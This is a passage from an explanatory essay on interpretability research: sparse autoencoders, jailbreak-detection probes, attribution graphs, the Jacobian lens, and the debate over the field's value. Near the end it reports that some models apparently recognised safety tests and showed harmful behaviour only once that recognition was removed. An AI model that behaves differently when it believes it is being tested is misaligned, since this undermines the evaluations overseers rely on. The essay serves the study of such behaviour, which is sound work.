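Training minimizes the squared error of this reconstruction plus λ times the sum of the strengths f, where λ is a number the researchers choose. The second term is a penalty that discourages the autoencoder from using many directions at once, but it also introduces distortions. If one feature has a true strength of 5 and λ is 2, the total is smallest when the autoencoder assigns a strength of 4, which lowers the penalty by 2 and adds only 1 to the squared error. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues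 proposed a design that reduces such problems.

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers used autoencoders to extract millions of features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified that feature, the model produced statements that it was the bridge. Many researchers hoped at the time that better autoencoders would produce a complete list of a model's concepts.

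In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether autoencoders were good enough to be useful for recognising harmful requests, including ones disguised by "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. They compared detectors built on a few autoencoder features with an ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations. They expected the autoencoder detectors to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples. But these detectors did nearly as well as the probe on familiar examples and worse on new ones, where the probe was almost perfect.

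The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of its best features for spotting harmful requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well without recognising harm. Smith and colleagues corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe. They think simpler methods might also have revealed the flaw.

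The group stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, largely because of these results and similar ones elsewhere. Smith and colleagues still recommended autoencoders for exploring strange behaviour in a model, but they doubted that autoencoders would transform the field and were unsure whether a model has one true set of concepts to find.

Other tests of sparse autoencoders have also been discouraging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks that at first seemed to suit them. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough method for comparison. Nobody knows a real model's true features, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues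 (2026) used artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. This is a bad sign for a method that was mainly supposed to find the right parts, though results on artificial data may not carry over to real models.

### Attribution graphs

In the same month that Google DeepMind pulled back, Anthropic published its most ambitious use of such features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a model's features influence one another, rather than only listing them. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the model's perceptron layers with only a few features active at a time. They substituted it for those layers to make a "replacement model". For a given prompt, they also held the attention patterns fixed, so that each feature's influence on the next could be calculated by multiplying and adding.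 The result is an attribution graph, a diagram that runs from the words of the prompt through the active features to the answer. The researchers then checked the diagram by changing the same features in the original model.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that customers were using at the time. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku writes one word at a time, but it planned how the second line would end before writing the line's first word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at that point. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme.

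The model's method for addition was more surprising. To calculate 36 + 59, it estimates the size of the answer and separately works out the last digit from the fact that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. Neither of the two pocket calculators worked this way, since one carried and the other looked up complete sums. When someone asks the model how it did the sum, it describes carrying the 1. It presumably learned that explanation from text people wrote, so its explanation is a poor guide to how it adds.

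The last-digit feature was also active outside ordinary sums, for example on a journal citation where the model had to work out the year from the volume number. A part found by drawing a graph for one prompt therefore does the same job elsewhere.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were among the successes. Even in those, the graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, a graph can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. The transcoder also makes mistakes, which the researchers include in the graphs as unexplained contributions. According to *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, even the largest transcoder by itself predicted the same most likely next word as the original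 model on only half of the prompts.

A tidy graph may also misrepresent how the model reaches its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests transcoders on a small logical model whose workings are known. The transcoder can replace several consecutive steps in the model with a sum of single steps that gives the same answer. The usual penalty on active features encourages this, because shortcuts are penalized less than a full account of the steps. The graph would then predict the output correctly but be wrong about what happens if a middle step fails. In preliminary evidence from real language models, different kinds of transcoder sometimes produce very different circuits for the same behaviour.

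Other researchers have reproduced the method itself. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations worked together to repeat and extend it.

### Words a model is ready to say

Attribution graphs take a lot of work and explain one prompt at a time. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that tells researchers less about mechanisms but is much easier to apply. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns activations in the middle of a model into a list of words. For each layer, the researchers calculated

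J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in this layer)

for every pair of numbers in the two layers. They averaged over 1,000 pieces of text and over all later positions in each. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, and then turning the result into word scores as the model itself does at the end, shows which words those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. The averaging matters because an activation might lead to a certain word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text.

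When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted. The lens found words that the model did not write, including "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, and "thoughts" and "consciousness". When the researchers asked models to read code or search results, the lens revealed that the models had detected a bug or an attempt to trick them.

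Gurnee and colleagues compare these hidden words to the contents of a "global workspace". According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its work in separate processes that we are unaware of. We become conscious of a piece of information, meaning that we can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared space that many of these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can also report the contents that the lens picks out, keep them active when asked, and use them for different purposes. When these contents were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on more complex reasoning. The researchers take no position on whether a model has experiences.

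The researchers also tested a prediction of the theory. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone stopped it and asked it to reflect, without training its behaviour on the tasks. It then behaved better on uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement. This is unusually good evidence, because few people would have expected the result without the theory. However, it supports a general claim about how the model is organised, and does not show that anyone can use the lens to predict what the model will do on an arbitrary new prompt.

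The method may be useful for testing whether models are safe. The lens sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" while a model was taking a safety test, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed the representations of these words, some models showed harmful behaviour that had not otherwise appeared.

A list of words does not show how the model arrived at them. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features lie outside the supposed workspace. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the brain also has gaps. In the theory, signals pass back and forth between the workspace and the processes that use it, but within one step of a language model they travel only forwards.

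Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on the work. Two of them were neuroscientists who had helped to develop the theory that inspired it, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the paper was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Such scrutiny is valuable, but it is not independent replication. Other researchers can start repeating the experiments on the open models for which Neuronpedia shows the lens's results.

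### Has the effort paid off?

Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in May 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade. They pointed to a series of methods that had excited and then disappointed researchers, including pictures of what single neurons respond to, saliency maps, and sparse autoencoders.

This criticism was harsh but nearly right about practical benefits. It was too sweeping about understanding, because the account of modular addition has held up well and Wang and colleagues' circuit led to a correct prediction about new sentences. Both are real explanations, even though there was no practical need for a neural network that adds modulo 113. The workspace results came later, and if other researchers confirm them, the criticism will be harder to defend.

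Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to work from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems without following every molecule. They favour representation engineering, an approach that Hendrycks helped to develop. For example, researchers might record a model's activity on honest and dishonest statements and take the difference between the averages as a direction for honesty. They can then monitor the model's activity along that direction, or push the activity along it to make the model more honest. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that single components can't matter very much, because models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers.

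Google DeepMind's results partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott, because a linear probe, which like the methods they favor looks for one direction across many units, beat the autoencoders. But detecting or controlling honesty doesn't explain how the model produces an honest answer. A direction calculated from averages may also miss the rare, dangerous cases that Hendrycks and Hiscott say short explanations leave out. If a network still works after losing a layer, that doesn't show the layer's parts are unimportant. GPT-2 small performed almost as well without its name movers, which normally contribute much to its answer, because it had backups.

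Some interpretability researchers think critics have drawn the wrong lesson from the autoencoder results. Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic, argued in a discussion of Google DeepMind's findings that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not beat a linear probe at spotting harmful requests, so the test is weak evidence about whether autoencoders find the right concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that the decision also rested on failures in several other applications, and that uses for autoencoders should have been easier to find if they were as good as people had hoped.

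Marks expects interpretability to be most useful where no data exist to separate good reasoning from bad. In one of his experiments, a program that guessed people's professions from short biographies had learned to rely on their gender. He and his colleagues used interpretable features to remove the gender information, without any examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that this made the task less impressive, but thinks that harder cases will have no such easy fix. For instance, it may be hard to collect data that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what its user believes. Another participant doubted that such cases would come up much in practice, because people could put the same effort into collecting better data.

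Despite these disagreements, neither side thinks that explanations must be complete to be useful. Marks has long doubted that exhaustive, highly accurate explanations would be much more useful than rough ones, and thinks that if interpretability is ever going to help, rough explanations should help already. Smith and colleagues say that a decent approximation may be enough to debug a model or catch it deceiving people. They planned to turn to more specific questions, such as how further training changes a model's internals and how models work when they have been deliberately trained to deceive. On Neuronpedia, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Tom McGrath of Goodfire AI compare the study of AI models to biology, because nobody designed the mechanisms that either field studies.
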